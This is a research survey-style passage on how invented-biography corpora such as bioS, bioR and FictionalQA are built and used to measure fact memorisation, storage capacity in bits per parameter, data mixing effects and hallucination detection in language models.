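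In bioS, every attribute is drawn independently except the city of work, which the employer determines. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) leaves out the city of work and keeps the other five attributes.

Independent draws allow many people to share a value. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, no two people have the same profession, hobby or salary, and the salaries are not round numbers, so a model gains nothing by guessing a common figure. But uniqueness makes people's facts depend slightly on one another, since one person's profession can't be anyone else's. If the list held exactly 400 professions for the 400 people, the whole assignment would carry log₂(400!) bits, or about 7.2 per person. Treating each person's profession as independent would give log₂ 400, or about 8.6 bits per person.

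### Real facts can often be guessed

Outside such corpora, names, places, degrees and jobs predict one another. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) describes a method that predicts nationality from a name by asking a language model to recall people it associates with that name. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) tested GPT-2 XL on made-up subjects, about which it can't have memorised anything, and the model still linked "Adolphe Trudeau" to Quebec. The researchers' filters for this kind of guess found no cue in 1,771 confident answers, including the Trudeau one.

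Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on a table of 10 million real companies, then asked them about companies that were not in the training data. For most attributes, the models guessed some answers exactly right. A region in a company's name indicated its longitude, and a "fruit shop" usually has far less registered capital than an "investment company". The attributes that were easiest to guess for unseen companies were also the easiest to memorise for companies in the training data. A high memorisation score on real facts may therefore partly reflect how predictable those facts are.

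Lu and colleagues consider the gap between random and real facts "non-negligible", and Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge that a person's major in bioS may not suit their employer's business. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, the major does match the employer's business. But the employer is also one of the two attributes with contradictory values, so a model could use the major to narrow down the possible employers.

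### The employer and the city of work

Allen-Zhu and Li report that, of all the attributes in bioS, models are worst at extracting the city of work. This can be hard to see in the raw scores, because always answering "New York" gets many cities right. The difficulty in extracting the city disappears when each person has five reworded and shuffled biographies.

In the fixed order, the city always follows the employer that determines it, and the model doesn't link the city firmly to the person's name even when every sentence repeats the full name. With five such biographies per person, the position probe identifies the city from the first measuring point for only 58.8% of people, compared with 98.1% for the employer and more than 98% for the other attributes. Just before the biography states the employer, the probe identifies the employer every time and the city 72.0% of the time. After the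 employer appears, the figure for the city rises to 99.9%.

The model has therefore stored Anya's employer under her name and learned which city goes with each employer, but it often can't combine the two facts without first writing down the employer's name. In support of this explanation, Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model may correctly answer "Which company and where did Anya work" but fail when the question asks for the place first. If it names the company first, it can use that name to find the city, as it did in the biographies.

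### Keeping sentences in pairs

In bioS, a person's birth city, unlike their city of work, is drawn independently of their other attributes, including birth date. A model may still learn to rely on one of the two birth facts to predict the other, as it does when trained on bioS single. Allen-Zhu and Li examined this with the bioS couple corpus, in which each biography's six sentences form three pairs: birth date and birth city, university and major, employer and city of work. The order within a pair never changes, but the program shuffles the pairs, which gives 3! = 6 arrangements. Each person has one, two or five biographies.

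For each attribute, the experimenters compared the probe's accuracy after the biography had stated different combinations of the other five attributes. Accuracy on the second attribute of a pair rose substantially once the first had appeared. Giving each person more biographies weakened this effect but did not remove it.

Allen-Zhu and Li interpret this as one attribute becoming linked to another. The result is good evidence that the second attribute is not fully attached to the name, since the probe would otherwise detect it earlier, but weaker evidence that the first attribute supplies the answer. The sentences in a pair are always adjacent, so any probe position between the university and the major is just before the major. The model is about to predict the major there, and may be using the name, the wording and every earlier fact to do so.

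The size of the lists from which attributes are drawn also matters. In a corpus of this size, a person shares a birth date with 1.5 others on average, so the date is a strong clue to that person's birth city. A university has about 333 people, spread over 100 majors, so it is almost no help in predicting the major unless the model combines it with something else. Even when attributes are drawn independently, a fact can still identify someone in the training data, although it isn't a useful clue about new people.

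### A surname that predicts a birthplace

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) made attributes depend on surnames. They generated 20,000 profiles with the six attributes of bioS and assigned particular values to surnames, much as a surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. With probability ρ, a person gets the value assigned to their surname. Otherwise, the program picks uniformly at random from the whole list, as in bioS. The surname gives no information about the value at ρ = 0 and fully determines it at ρ = 1.

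*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) presents a theoretical model of learning in which a fraction ε of the labels are random facts and the rest follow a rule. The fraction ε plays much the same role as 1 − ρ in the surname experiment.

To see what ρ does to the amount of information, take a birth city from a list of 200. At ρ = 0 it carries log₂ 200 ≈ 7.64 bits. At ρ = 0.9, the probability of the surname's city is 0.9 + 0.1/200 = 0.9005, because the even draw sometimes lands on that city too. The other 199 cities share the remaining 0.0995. Someone who knows the surname still has to learn whether the person is an exception and, if so, which other city is right:

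H(city | surname) = H(exception or not) + 0.0995 × log₂ 199 ≈ 0.47 + 0.76 = 1.23 bits.

| ρ | Correct answers from the surname alone | Information left in the birth city |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 7.64 bits |
| 0.5 | 50.25% | 4.80 bits |
| 0.9 | 90.05% | 1.23 bits |
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits |

This greatly affects any count of stored knowledge. With 100,000 people and 1,000 surnames, as in bioS, and ρ = 0.9, a model could learn which city goes with each surname, using about 7,600 bits, and store nothing about individuals. It would answer about 90% of questions correctly. A scorer who counted 7.64 bits for each correct answer would calculate a total of about 688,000 bits, which is 90 times too many. Even a perfect model would need only about 130,000 bits, for the surname table and 1.23 bits per person.

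The no-knowledge baseline that Zucchet and colleagues use would have to change as well. For this attribute, the expected loss of a model with no information about individuals would fall from 5.3 to 0.85 nats. An experimenter who kept the old baseline would mistake knowledge of surnames for knowledge of people. A simple safeguard is to score the exceptions (about 10% of the people) separately, because a model that relies on the surname will get all of them wrong.

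### What happens as ρ rises

Wang and colleagues pretrained models similar to GPT-2 on biographies of 10,000 of the people, with 50 templates per person and four passes over the data. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about 5,000 of these people and tested recall on the other 5,000. They also included fine-tuning questions about people who were not in the corpus, with the answer "I don't know". This refusal fine-tuning should teach a model to decline when it has no information. A second test used 5,000 more unknown people, whose names followed the same distribution as the known people's.

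As ρ rose, the models recalled substantially less about known people and refused questions about unknown people less often. Models from 100 million to 1 billion parameters showed the same decline.

The drop in recall is surprising, because a higher ρ makes the right answer easier to guess. At ρ = 0.9, a model could do very well on an attribute that depends on the surname by guessing from the surname alone. One possible explanation is that refusal fine-tuning requires the model to distinguish people whose biographies it was trained on from other people. When a surname already predicts the city, the model needs to store less about each individual, so it may have trouble telling whether a particular Forger was in those biographies. It would then refuse questions about some people who were and answer questions about some who weren't.

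False answers also became harder to detect. Wang and colleagues created nonexistent people by changing the middle names of 2,000 people in the training data. They asked the models for the birthplaces of both groups and applied several detectors to the answers. Some detectors measure how uncertain the model is about its next token, one uses its attention, and one is a linear probe on its internal state. Some worked well at ρ = 0, but performance fell sharply as ρ rose, and most were unreliable at ρ = 0.9. The models' answers about nonexistent people also matched the surname's assigned value more often, which is fairly direct evidence that the models were using the surname.

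The same problem appeared in SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing model. For this test, the researchers had a Qwen model rewrite the biographies in more natural prose and mixed the rewritten versions with ordinary web text. The failure therefore doesn't depend on templates or on training from scratch.

A mathematical model in the same paper suggests why confidence is a poor guide here. In one region of the input space, labels follow a pattern 99% of the time, and in another they are random. The researchers prove, under technical assumptions, that a broad class of methods that fit every training example and still generalise well will be confident even about unseen inputs in the first region. A method that only memorises is easy to check because it isn't confident about any new input, but it can't generalise.

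These confident answers may not all be failures. The experiment defines every answer about a nonexistent person as wrong, but if the person were real and came from the same population, the surname would give the right birthplace 90% of the time at ρ = 0.9. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo et al., 2026) points out that a confident claim about an unseen case may be a valid inference or a hallucination. The model is wrong to state the birthplace as a fact when it should present it as a likely guess.

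Correlation between facts and wording causes similar problems. Wang and colleagues also linked the phrasing of a question to the attribute it asked about. As the link grew stronger, recall and refusals fell again, and a detector based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text, went from nearly perfect to poor. Templated corpora normally avoid this because the program chooses the template independently of the value.

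### Testing the idea on GPT-5

To see whether something similar happens outside invented biographies, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Nobody can set ρ for the real world, so they estimated the strength of an association from Wikipedia. They took the entities in the question and in the model's most common answer out of ten, and calculated

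J = (articles that mention both) / (articles that mention either).

As J rose, the models reported higher confidence and gave the same answer more consistently, even when it was wrong. The researchers could also run the detectors from the biography experiments on the two smaller open models. Every detector became less accurate as J rose, and most did little better than chance on the 20% of questions with the strongest associations. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, the researchers could measure only confidence and consistency.

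One question is which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The model answered the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" has a J of 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one. Adve's name is also more closely associated with the wrong answer (0.0006 versus 0.0002), so the error doesn't have to come from a stereotype about her profession. True statements about her and the ACM might have misled the model.

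That example shows the weakness of J as a substitute for ρ. Two names can occur together because one is a misleading clue to the other, or because articles often state a true connection between them. J may also vary with how well known the subjects are and how hard the questions are, and Wikipedia is only part of these models' training data. The results on real questions are consistent with the surname experiment, but they are correlations, whereas in the biographies the experimenters changed ρ and kept everything else fixed.

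### Does rewriting bring the correlations back?

When Llama writes a bioR biography, the six listed facts stay independent because the program has already drawn them, and resampling replaces only the text. But the details Llama adds tend to fit those facts. Wade's job title fits his employer, and Kenny's internship with a New York senator fits his Political Science degree from a New York college. Kenny's home in Brooklyn also fits the college, but not his job in Wisconsin.

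Such details can make a listed fact easier to predict from the text around it. If ten of the 263 employers were insurance companies, the words "insurance agent" would reduce the information needed to identify the employer from 8.0 bits to about 3.3. Training would then probably reward a model for linking the employer to the job title rather than to the name.

Llama's additions, such as job titles, should make much less difference to questions. "Which company did Johnathan Charles Wade work for?" contains no job title, and the name is still independent of the employer. A model could use Wade's job title to narrow down the employer, but only if it had stored the title and could recall it from his name. The guessing baseline stays the same unless Llama's additions depend on the names.

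Llama seems to restore the usual link between first names and pronouns when it writes the bioR biographies, though no question in the test asks about pronouns. In bioS, the program assigns pronouns at random, so Aidan Alexa Dennis is "she" and Alondra Bennett Rooney is "they". The three bioR prompts that Allen-Zhu and Li print refer only to "the person", but Llama writes "her" for Nicole and "he" for Hunter and Johnathan.

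All of this is inferred from a few published samples and has not been measured. An experimenter could test it by hiding the employer in each biography and training a classifier to guess it from the remaining text, once for bioS and once for bioR. The classifier would have to be tested on people it had not seen in training, so that it couldn't rely on memory. Above-chance accuracy on bioR would show that Llama's additions carry information about the employer. On bioS, the classifier would have to ignore the city of work, which often identifies the employer.

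### Facts that follow from other facts

Independent attributes also limit what an experimenter can ask. Anya was born in Princeton, but bioS contains no facts about Princeton, so a question can't continue from there. The network of people in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* removes this limit. It includes eight symmetric relations and eight inverse pairs, and a question can follow several relations in a row, for example from a person to a sibling, the sibling's employee, the employee's mentor and the mentor's best friend.

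The experimenters generated two sets of 10,000 biographies, one for the model to learn and one to provide in prompts, with 5,000 entities in both. Each question involved two to five steps, and every intermediate answer had to be an entity from which the next step could start, so a corpus of independent attributes could not have supported this test. On questions about learned facts, a model trained to write out its steps scored 94.0% on sequences of relations that it had practised on other people, 82.3% on new sequences of familiar relations, and 3.7% on sequences that included a relation no training question had used.

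Counting the information becomes harder, however. Suppose a program pairs 10,000 people at random as married couples. Naming one person's spouse takes log₂ 9,999 ≈ 13.3 bits, but each pairing determines the spouse of two people. The complete list of couples contains only about 5.9 bits per person, less than half of what adding 13.3 bits for each person would suggest.

A model may not benefit from this saving. Lu and colleagues trained models on the company data to give an attribute from a company's name and the name from the attribute. If a model stored the two directions as one fact, learning both for the same companies should have been easier than learning one direction for some companies and the reverse for others, but the memorisation rates were similar. The same was true of facts the model could have calculated, such as the difference between two companies' longitudes. Closely related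 attributes of one company, however, such as its type and the code for that type, were easier to memorise together than separately. The information in a corpus is therefore a lower limit on the space a model needs, and the extra space it uses depends on the kind of redundancy.

General rules and individual facts can also compete for a model's capacity. Xu and colleagues divide what a model retains from training into three parts: information about rules, information about facts that the rules don't determine, and a record of which examples were in the training set. A corpus of independent attributes has few rules to learn about the people, so nearly all the knowledge is of the second kind.

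To study the competition, they trained models on short symbolic statements in which two facts could imply a third. For example, the mother of someone's father is that person's grandmother. They kept the numbers of basic and implied facts the same and raised the number of rules from 16 to 256 and then 6,400. At a given model size, more rules led to more false statements that the model rated at least as likely as its least probable true fact. This happened less in larger models. Smaller models usually did best with a moderate share of implied facts in training, so adding more examples of a rule did not always help them distinguish true basic facts from false ones.

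## How many people should the corpus contain?

The number of people largely determines what an experiment can test. If the facts fill only a small part of a model's capacity, lack of space can't explain why the model fails to answer questions about them. Measuring how much a model can store requires enough facts to fill that capacity. The same corpus may be small for one model and too large for another. The result also depends on how often each fact appears in training.

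### Counting the bits

In bioS(N), each person's attributes carry about 47.6 bits. The model also has to learn which N of the N₀ = 160 million possible names belong to someone, which takes about log₂(N₀/N) bits per name. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore put the information in the corpus at

N log₂(N₀/N) + N log₂ S₀,

where S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes, so log₂ S₀ ≈ 47.6.

To find out how much of this a model has stored, they use its losses. Let p₁ be its average loss on a person's full name, p₂ its average loss on all of a person's attribute values together, and P its number of parameters. The capacity ratio is then

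R = [N log₂(N₀/e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀/e^p₂)] / P.

A model that has learned only the lists of possible names and values scores zero. A perfect model has p₂ = 0, but its p₁ can't fall below the natural logarithm of N, because it can't predict whose biography comes next. With p₁ at this minimum, the numerator equals the total above.

| People | Bits per name | Bits per person | Total bits | Parameters needed at 2 bits each |
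|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14.0 | 61.6 | 0.6 million | 0.3 million |
| 100,000 | 10.6 | 58.2 | 5.8 million | 2.9 million |
| 1 million | 7.3 | 54.9 | 55 million | 27 million |
| 10 million | 4.0 | 51.6 | 516 million | 258 million |
| 20 million | 3.0 | 50.6 | 1.01 billion | 506 million |

The extraction experiments of 2023 used 100,000 people. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 2.9 million parameters could store all their facts. The 124-million-parameter model that failed had about forty times the capacity it needed, or about thirty times if we exclude the parameters for unused tokens, as Allen-Zhu and Li do. The 682-million-parameter model had more than 230 times the capacity it needed and also failed. Since both models had ample capacity, they must have failed because of how they stored the facts.

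With ten million people, the same 124-million-parameter model could hold less than half of the facts. A wrong answer might then mean that the model never stored the fact, or that it stored it in a form that a question can't retrieve. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter would also have to test whether the model can complete the original biography.

A small corpus is also unsuitable for measuring capacity. Even if the 124-million-parameter model learned everything about 100,000 people, it would store only 0.05 bits per parameter, because the corpus contains nothing more to learn. Allen-Zhu notes in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* that measuring capacity requires varying both the number of people and the size of the model.

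The table's figures apply only to the lists behind bioS. In the corpus of *Adaptive-Depth Is a Finishing Stage*, a person's six attributes carry only 33.39 bits, partly because the corpus gives the day and month of birth but no year. At 2 bits per parameter, the paper's 50-million-parameter model could hold the attributes of about three million such people, not counting their names.

### The limit of storage

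Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on corpora of 10,000 to 10 million people, with 1,000 exposures to each fact. The best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter at every corpus size, and none stored more than 2.3. Models learned nearly everything when the corpus contained no more than 1.8 bits of information per parameter. At that limit, a corpus of 10 million people corresponds to a model of about 287 million parameters.

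There is less evidence for the largest corpora. From two million people upwards, the experimenters trained only one model size per corpus at 1,000 exposures, choosing a size they expected to be close to the capacity limit. They did this to save computation, since one run with ten million people took 8.5 days on 64 A100 processors. Each of these runs confirms the prediction for one model size, but they don't show how capacity changes with model size.

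With 100 exposures, models stored at most about 1 bit per parameter in tests with up to 20 million people. At that rate, storing ten million people's biographies would take a model of roughly 516 million parameters. The number of exposures also affects comparisons between architectures. At 100 exposures, GPT-2-style models stored 1.3 times as much as Llama-style ones, but at 1,000 the difference nearly disappeared. An experimenter who tried only one of these settings could reach the wrong general conclusion about which architecture stores more.

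The limit of 2 bits per parameter is specific to this kind of data. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) trained models on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each sequence carried 704 bits. The models stored 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the earlier figure of 2 bits from the losses and tested quantization (storing parameters at lower precision) separately, although the 2025 paper describes their figure as an estimate based on quantization. The difference between the two figures could come from the data, since random sequences have no names to connect with attributes and no stock phrases. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, ten million people would fit into about 143 million parameters instead of 258 million, but there would be ample room for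 100,000 people at either figure.

Very small collections of facts can give a misleadingly low capacity. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) measured capacity by finding the smallest model that could memorise every fact in a set. Capacity, counting the parameters that represent tokens, rose from 0.72 to about 2.2 bits per parameter as the sets grew, and was at least 2 from 1,560 facts onwards. The smallest successful model was also much larger when the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, so an apparent storage limit may partly result from poor training settings.

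### Does the failure to extract persist?

In footnotes to their 2023 paper, Allen-Zhu and Li say that similar results hold for up to 20 million people and a billion parameters, and refer to the capacity experiments in their 2024 paper. But those experiments test extraction on bioS(N), where every exposure has new wording and order, so they show that successful extraction carries over to millions of people. For corpora with one text per person, the 2024 paper cites the earlier extraction failure on 100,000 people.

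The failure probably persists in a larger corpus, because adding people hardly weakens the misleading clues. Among ten million people, only about one in 400 would share a combination of birth date, birth city and university with someone else, so a model reading fixed-order biographies could still predict nearly everyone's employer without using the name. The birth date alone would be a much weaker clue to the birth city, since about 150 other people would share it instead of 1.5, but the date and the wording of the first two sentences would together still identify more than 90% of people.

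### A longer wait before learning starts

A corpus can also be too large for the length of training, even if the model has room for it. Zucchet and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model on populations of 4,000 to 256,000 people. The model quickly learned which values are common, but its loss then stayed at the no-knowledge baseline before it began to learn about individuals. This plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people.

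Lack of capacity did not cause the plateau, since the attributes of 256,000 people in this corpus come to about 15 million bits and the model could hold 88 million at 2 bits per parameter. But a standard run includes only about two million biographies, which is 32 per person for a population of 64,000 and 8 per person for 256,000. The plateau may occur because a model must see several biographies of the same person before it can associate the values with that person.

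The model also has to learn to attend to the name. To test this, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model but replaced its attention weights with those of an already trained model. If the weights came from a model past its plateau, the new model had no plateau. Much of the plateau therefore seems to be spent learning what to attend to. An experimenter who stops a run during the plateau could mistake slow learning for a lack of capacity.

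### When some people appear more often

Zucchet and colleagues also varied how often each person appears. They ranked the people and picked the person at rank i with probability proportional to i^(−α). At α = 0 everyone is equally likely to be picked, and α = 1 gives Zipf's law, under which the second person appears half as often as the first. The plateau was shortest for α between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the size of the population. At α = 0.7, the most frequent of 64,000 people appears about 2,300 times as often as the least frequent.

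The biographies of people who appear often can teach the model to attend to names, a skill it can then apply to everyone else. But the rare people appear so seldom that the model learns their facts slowly. Uneven frequencies are therefore most useful when the population is large or training is short, because the plateau would otherwise take up most of the run.

A training schedule can avoid this trade-off. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model first on a subset of 128,000 people and then on all of them equally, and it reached 94.9% accuracy. To check whether training on fewer people throughout would have been enough, they trained another model on 83,000. Its accuracy was about 97.7% for those people, but that amounts to only 63.3% across the full 128,000.

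*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) finds something similar with sequences whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. Models tend to learn the rarer sequences later, but need fewer presentations to learn them. In 12-layer models, the number needed falls with rank k roughly as k^(−0.7), so a sequence 100 times further down the ranking needs about one twenty-fifth as many. In larger models, the pattern extends to rarer sequences. When the researchers switched to new data partway through training, the models needed fewer presentations to learn sequences of the same rank than before the switch, so the models had become better at memorising in general.

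How often each person's biography is repeated may matter less by the end of a long training run. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) trained models of 20 million to 210 million parameters on biographies and questions together, repeating some people's biographies more often than others. The models learned to answer questions about those people sooner, but after 100 passes all the held-out groups scored about 80%. The models saw questions throughout training, so the result may not hold when models train on biographies first.

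### Mixing the people with web text

Real training data contains much more than biographies, and this can change how many people a model learns about. The researchers behind *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* mixed invented biographies with educational web pages. They call the biographies' share of the training tokens the mixing ratio, r. With 320,000 people and a training run of 32 billion tokens, a 70-million-parameter model gave these results:

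| Mixing ratio r | Accuracy on biographies |
|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% |

Random guessing scores 0.44%, so the model learned almost nothing about individuals until biographies made up more than a quarter of the text. The change was more abrupt for a 410-million-parameter model trained on biographies of 1.28 million people, with accuracy rising from near zero at r = 0.3 to about 80% at r = 0.4. Model size had a similar threshold. At a fixed ratio, small models learned almost nothing, while those above a certain size scored over 60%.

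At 2 bits per parameter, the facts about 320,000 people would fit into roughly 9 million parameters, so the smaller model had room for them. At r = 0.2, its accuracy was still near zero after the researchers trained it 16 times as long, for about 3,000 exposures to each biography. When a model trains on biographies alone, 1,000 exposures are enough to reach its storage limit.

They explain this as competition for capacity. Suppose a model can store M bits and each fact has probability p of coming up in the biographies. Storing one more bit about people reduces the total loss by r × p, whichever fact it concerns. The loss on web text falls with capacity as A × M^(−a), where A and a are constants, so one more bit about the web reduces the total loss by (1 − r) × a × A × M^(−a−1). This gain is large for a small model and shrinks as the model grows. The model does best to learn about people only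 when

r × p > (1 − r) × a × A × M^(−a−1).

If N people appear equally often, p is proportional to 1/N. For small r, the threshold is therefore proportional to N / M^(a+1), so doubling the number of people doubles the share of the text that their biographies must make up.

To test the formula, the researchers divided 10,000 people into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies, and measured how often a group had to appear for a model to learn it. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.15, compared with a predicted power of 1.28. The formula fits the main runs less well. The 410-million-parameter model had nearly six times the parameters of the smaller one and was trained on four times as many people, so its threshold should have been lower, but it was slightly higher. At a given ratio, each person appeared only a quarter as often in its training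 data, which may explain the discrepancy, since the theory assumes sufficiently long training.

Removing people can therefore increase the total number of facts the model learns. The researchers kept r at 0.2 and trained the larger model on random subsets of the 1.28 million people. The accuracies below are for the full population.

| People kept | Approximate exposures per person | Accuracy across all 1.28 million |
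|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million | 50 | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 80 | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 89 | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 100 | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 200 | 23.5% |

The model trained on 720,000 people learned the equivalent of about 510,000 complete biographies, but the one trained on 800,000 learned almost nothing. With 320,000 people and about 200 exposures to each, a model learned about 94% of the facts. When the researchers trained on all 1.28 million people for four times as long, each person also had about 200 exposures, but accuracy stayed near zero. The difference is how much other text came between one biography of a person and the next, since the number of exposures alone can't explain these results.

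Allen-Zhu and Li found a related effect in 2024 using only invented people. One eighth of the training tokens described the people they wanted the model to learn about, and the rest described a population of 100 million, each of whom appeared a few times at most. At 100 exposures, the model stored 20 times less about the first group than it did without the extra people. Even at 1,000 exposures, it stored 1.3 times less than a model with 100 exposures and no extra people. When the other seven eighths described only 1,000 people over and over, there was no loss.

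Marking the useful biographies with a special token at the start reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Dilution therefore does much less harm when a marker distinguishes the texts that contain facts worth learning. The repetitive style of templated biographies might serve as such a marker when they are mixed with web text, but *Data Mixing* shows that a distinctive style is not always enough.

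### What rewriting makes expensive

Templates make it easy to choose a number of people that suits the question. The number is harder to raise with model-written biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li used 40 versions per person for the one million people in bioR. At that rate, twenty million people would require 800 million biographies, or about 440 GB.

The number of people matters little for experiments on extraction, where 100,000 people with a few versions each are plenty, but it limits what one can conclude about capacity. One million people are enough to fill a model of about 27 million parameters, so the evidence that models can also store about 2 bits per parameter from rewritten text comes from models no larger than that. For models of several hundred million parameters, the evidence for this limit comes from templated text. No result suggests that the limit would be very different for rewritten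 text, but larger models might handle the details Llama adds, such as job titles and hobbies, differently from small ones.

### Small corpora in large pretrained models

Many later studies use far fewer people and fine-tune a model already trained on much ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 people and models of 2.8 to 4 billion parameters. If each person's facts amount to about 60 bits, all the facts together would take up roughly a ten-thousandth of such a model's capacity. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* used only 400 people and a 180-million-parameter model.

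This design takes little compute and suits comparisons of training procedures. Because the people are invented, the model starts with no knowledge of the answers, which *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) confirmed by asking its base models about the people before training. The model has ample capacity for the facts, so a difference between two procedures must come from how it learns or retrieves them. Zhang and colleagues could attribute the advantage of mixed training to retrieval because the models had stored the biographies under both procedures.

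But these experiments can't measure the limit of storage, and they are a poor guide to how long a new model takes to start learning about individuals, because a pretrained model has probably already learned to attend to names. Zhang and colleagues also note that their data is clean and balanced and doesn't contradict anything the model learned in pretraining, and that their conclusions apply to facts added by fine-tuning, not facts from pretraining.

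Small corpora also make measurements less precise. If an experimenter invents 1,000 people and asks one question about each of the 500 held-out ones, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. With 50,000 held-out people, the margin is about 0.4 points. In Li and colleagues' experiment on writing styles, the model preferred the newspaper version of a person's employer to the social-media version 52.5% of the time. If each of the 1,000 people contributed one comparison, that result is within the margin of error of 50%, or no preference.

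The test can also be easier than it looks. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, the model reads three statements from a biography and must complete the fourth. It trained on all 24 orders of these statements for about 27 passes, so it has already seen each complete text. The three earlier statements may also be enough to identify the person without the name. This tests memorisation, which suits a study of whether a model can keep some of its abilities locked, but it does not show that the model could answer a question about the person.

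A study that tests only the new people can miss damage to older knowledge. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on 64,000 people and then fine-tuned it on new ones. Within a few hundred steps, its performance on the original people collapsed, while it had learned very little about the new ones. The damage was greater with more new people, and mixing in some of the old biographies only partly prevented it. Fine-tuning on people who were already in the corpus but appeared rarely did not cause the same rapid loss, and accuracy on these 120,000 rarer people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

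## What changes when the language model also invents the facts?

In a rewritten corpus such as bioR, the language model may add a hobby or a job title, but a program has already drawn the tested facts at random. When the language model also invents the facts, the experimenter has to work out afterwards which facts the documents contain and how easily a model could guess them without having read the documents. The success rate of such guesses depends on which facts the language model tends to invent.

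### From seed event to question

Kirchenbauer and colleagues built FictionalQA in stages, and GPT-4o did nearly all the writing. GPT-4o first wrote 100 seed events, each a short paragraph about something that never happened. Each prompt included a year and some random words to increase variety. The instructions excluded time travel, space travel and similar themes to keep the events plausible.

GPT-4o then expanded each seed into a fact sheet, which lists people and organisations, events, places, times and reasons. It wrote 15 documents from each sheet: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts. It then wrote five questions about each of the 1,500 documents.

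Some of these 7,500 questions might be answerable without the documents. To find them, the experimenters had GPT-4o attempt every question twice, once with the document and once with only the question. They kept the questions it failed without the document and removed exact duplicates, which left 3,036.

This filter is useful but incomplete. The prompt told GPT-4o to say so if it did not know the answer, so a question could pass even if GPT-4o would often have guessed correctly when forced to answer. The filter also doesn't test what a model might guess after reading many other documents by the same writer.

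For most tests, the experimenters turned the questions into multiple choice. A small Llama model picked the three wrong options from the answers to other questions, based on grammatical similarity. The options were uneven in quality. "Western and Eastern" appears in nearly a third of the lists, including one for a question about who discovered a phenomenon. Another list offers both "shared suffering" and "shared suffering and humanity". Options like these help explain why larger models scored above the 25% expected by chance before any training, and why accuracy levelled off around 50%. The 2026 revision adds a new set of options written by GPT-5 mini, but the published experiments use the old ones.

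### Fact sheets against documents

The experimenters continued training existing Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. When they tried 50% and 100% fiction, the models seemed to memorise the documents without first improving on related text. Before this extra training, the models could almost never complete the last 50 tokens of a document, and they never learned to do so for documents held back from training. This is good evidence that the texts were new to them.

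Kirchenbauer and colleagues made several versions of the training data. One leaves out a third of the events. Another covers every event but leaves out one document in each style, and others leave out a whole style, such as news. A further version includes the fact sheets for two thirds of the events but none of the documents.

The models memorised the fact sheets fastest, but fact sheets improved their answers to questions the least. Documents covering all the events improved them the most, and documents covering two thirds of the events fell in between. The small gain from fact sheets is a little surprising, since a plain list of names and dates looks like the easiest text to learn facts from, but it fits the models' failure to extract facts after training on bioS single.

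The comparison is seriously confounded because the set of fact sheets is much smaller than the set of documents, as the researchers acknowledge in a footnote. The model trained on about 66 fact sheets in one case and about 1,000 documents in the other. With batches of 128 sequences and a fixed 5% share of fiction, 500 training steps would take it through the documents about three times and the fact sheets more than 40 times. Format, repetition and the number of distinct texts therefore all change together. The questions may also favour the documents, because GPT-4o wrote each question based on a particular document, and the answer may not be on the fact sheet. Training on 15 differently worded and ordered fact sheets per event would be a fairer test of the format.

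### Better answers about events the model never read about

Leaving out a third of the events should have shown how much of the improvement came from learning facts. A model that had learned only facts would improve on questions about the events in its training data and on no others. The results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model were very different:

| Questions | Number | Before training | After training |
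|---|---|---|---|
| About events in the training data | 1,984 | 31.9% | 45.3% |
| About withheld events | 1,052 | 30.5% | 43.4% |

Accuracy rose by 13.4 points on the events the model had read about and by 12.9 points on those it had not. Training on web text alone did not improve accuracy, so the fiction must have caused both gains. The final difference of 1.9 points could be due to chance with this many questions.

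A model trained on bioS also benefits from learning which answers are common, but the experimenter can calculate how much that helps. In FictionalQA, the experimenter can measure this benefit only with the withheld events, which suggest that the 45.3% should be compared with 43.4% rather than 25%.

Part of the gain came from the model no longer choosing one wrong answer, "Western and Eastern". It had originally chosen that answer for 26% of the newly correct questions about training events and 30% of those about withheld events. The form of the correct answer seems to matter too. Of the questions about training events that the model first got wrong, it later got right 34.6% of those whose answer appeared word for word in the source document and 12.4% of the others. For withheld events the figures were 32.0% and 12.1%, although the model had never read those documents. Answers that GPT-4o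 copied from a document are therefore probably easier to pick out of a list, perhaps because many are short names.

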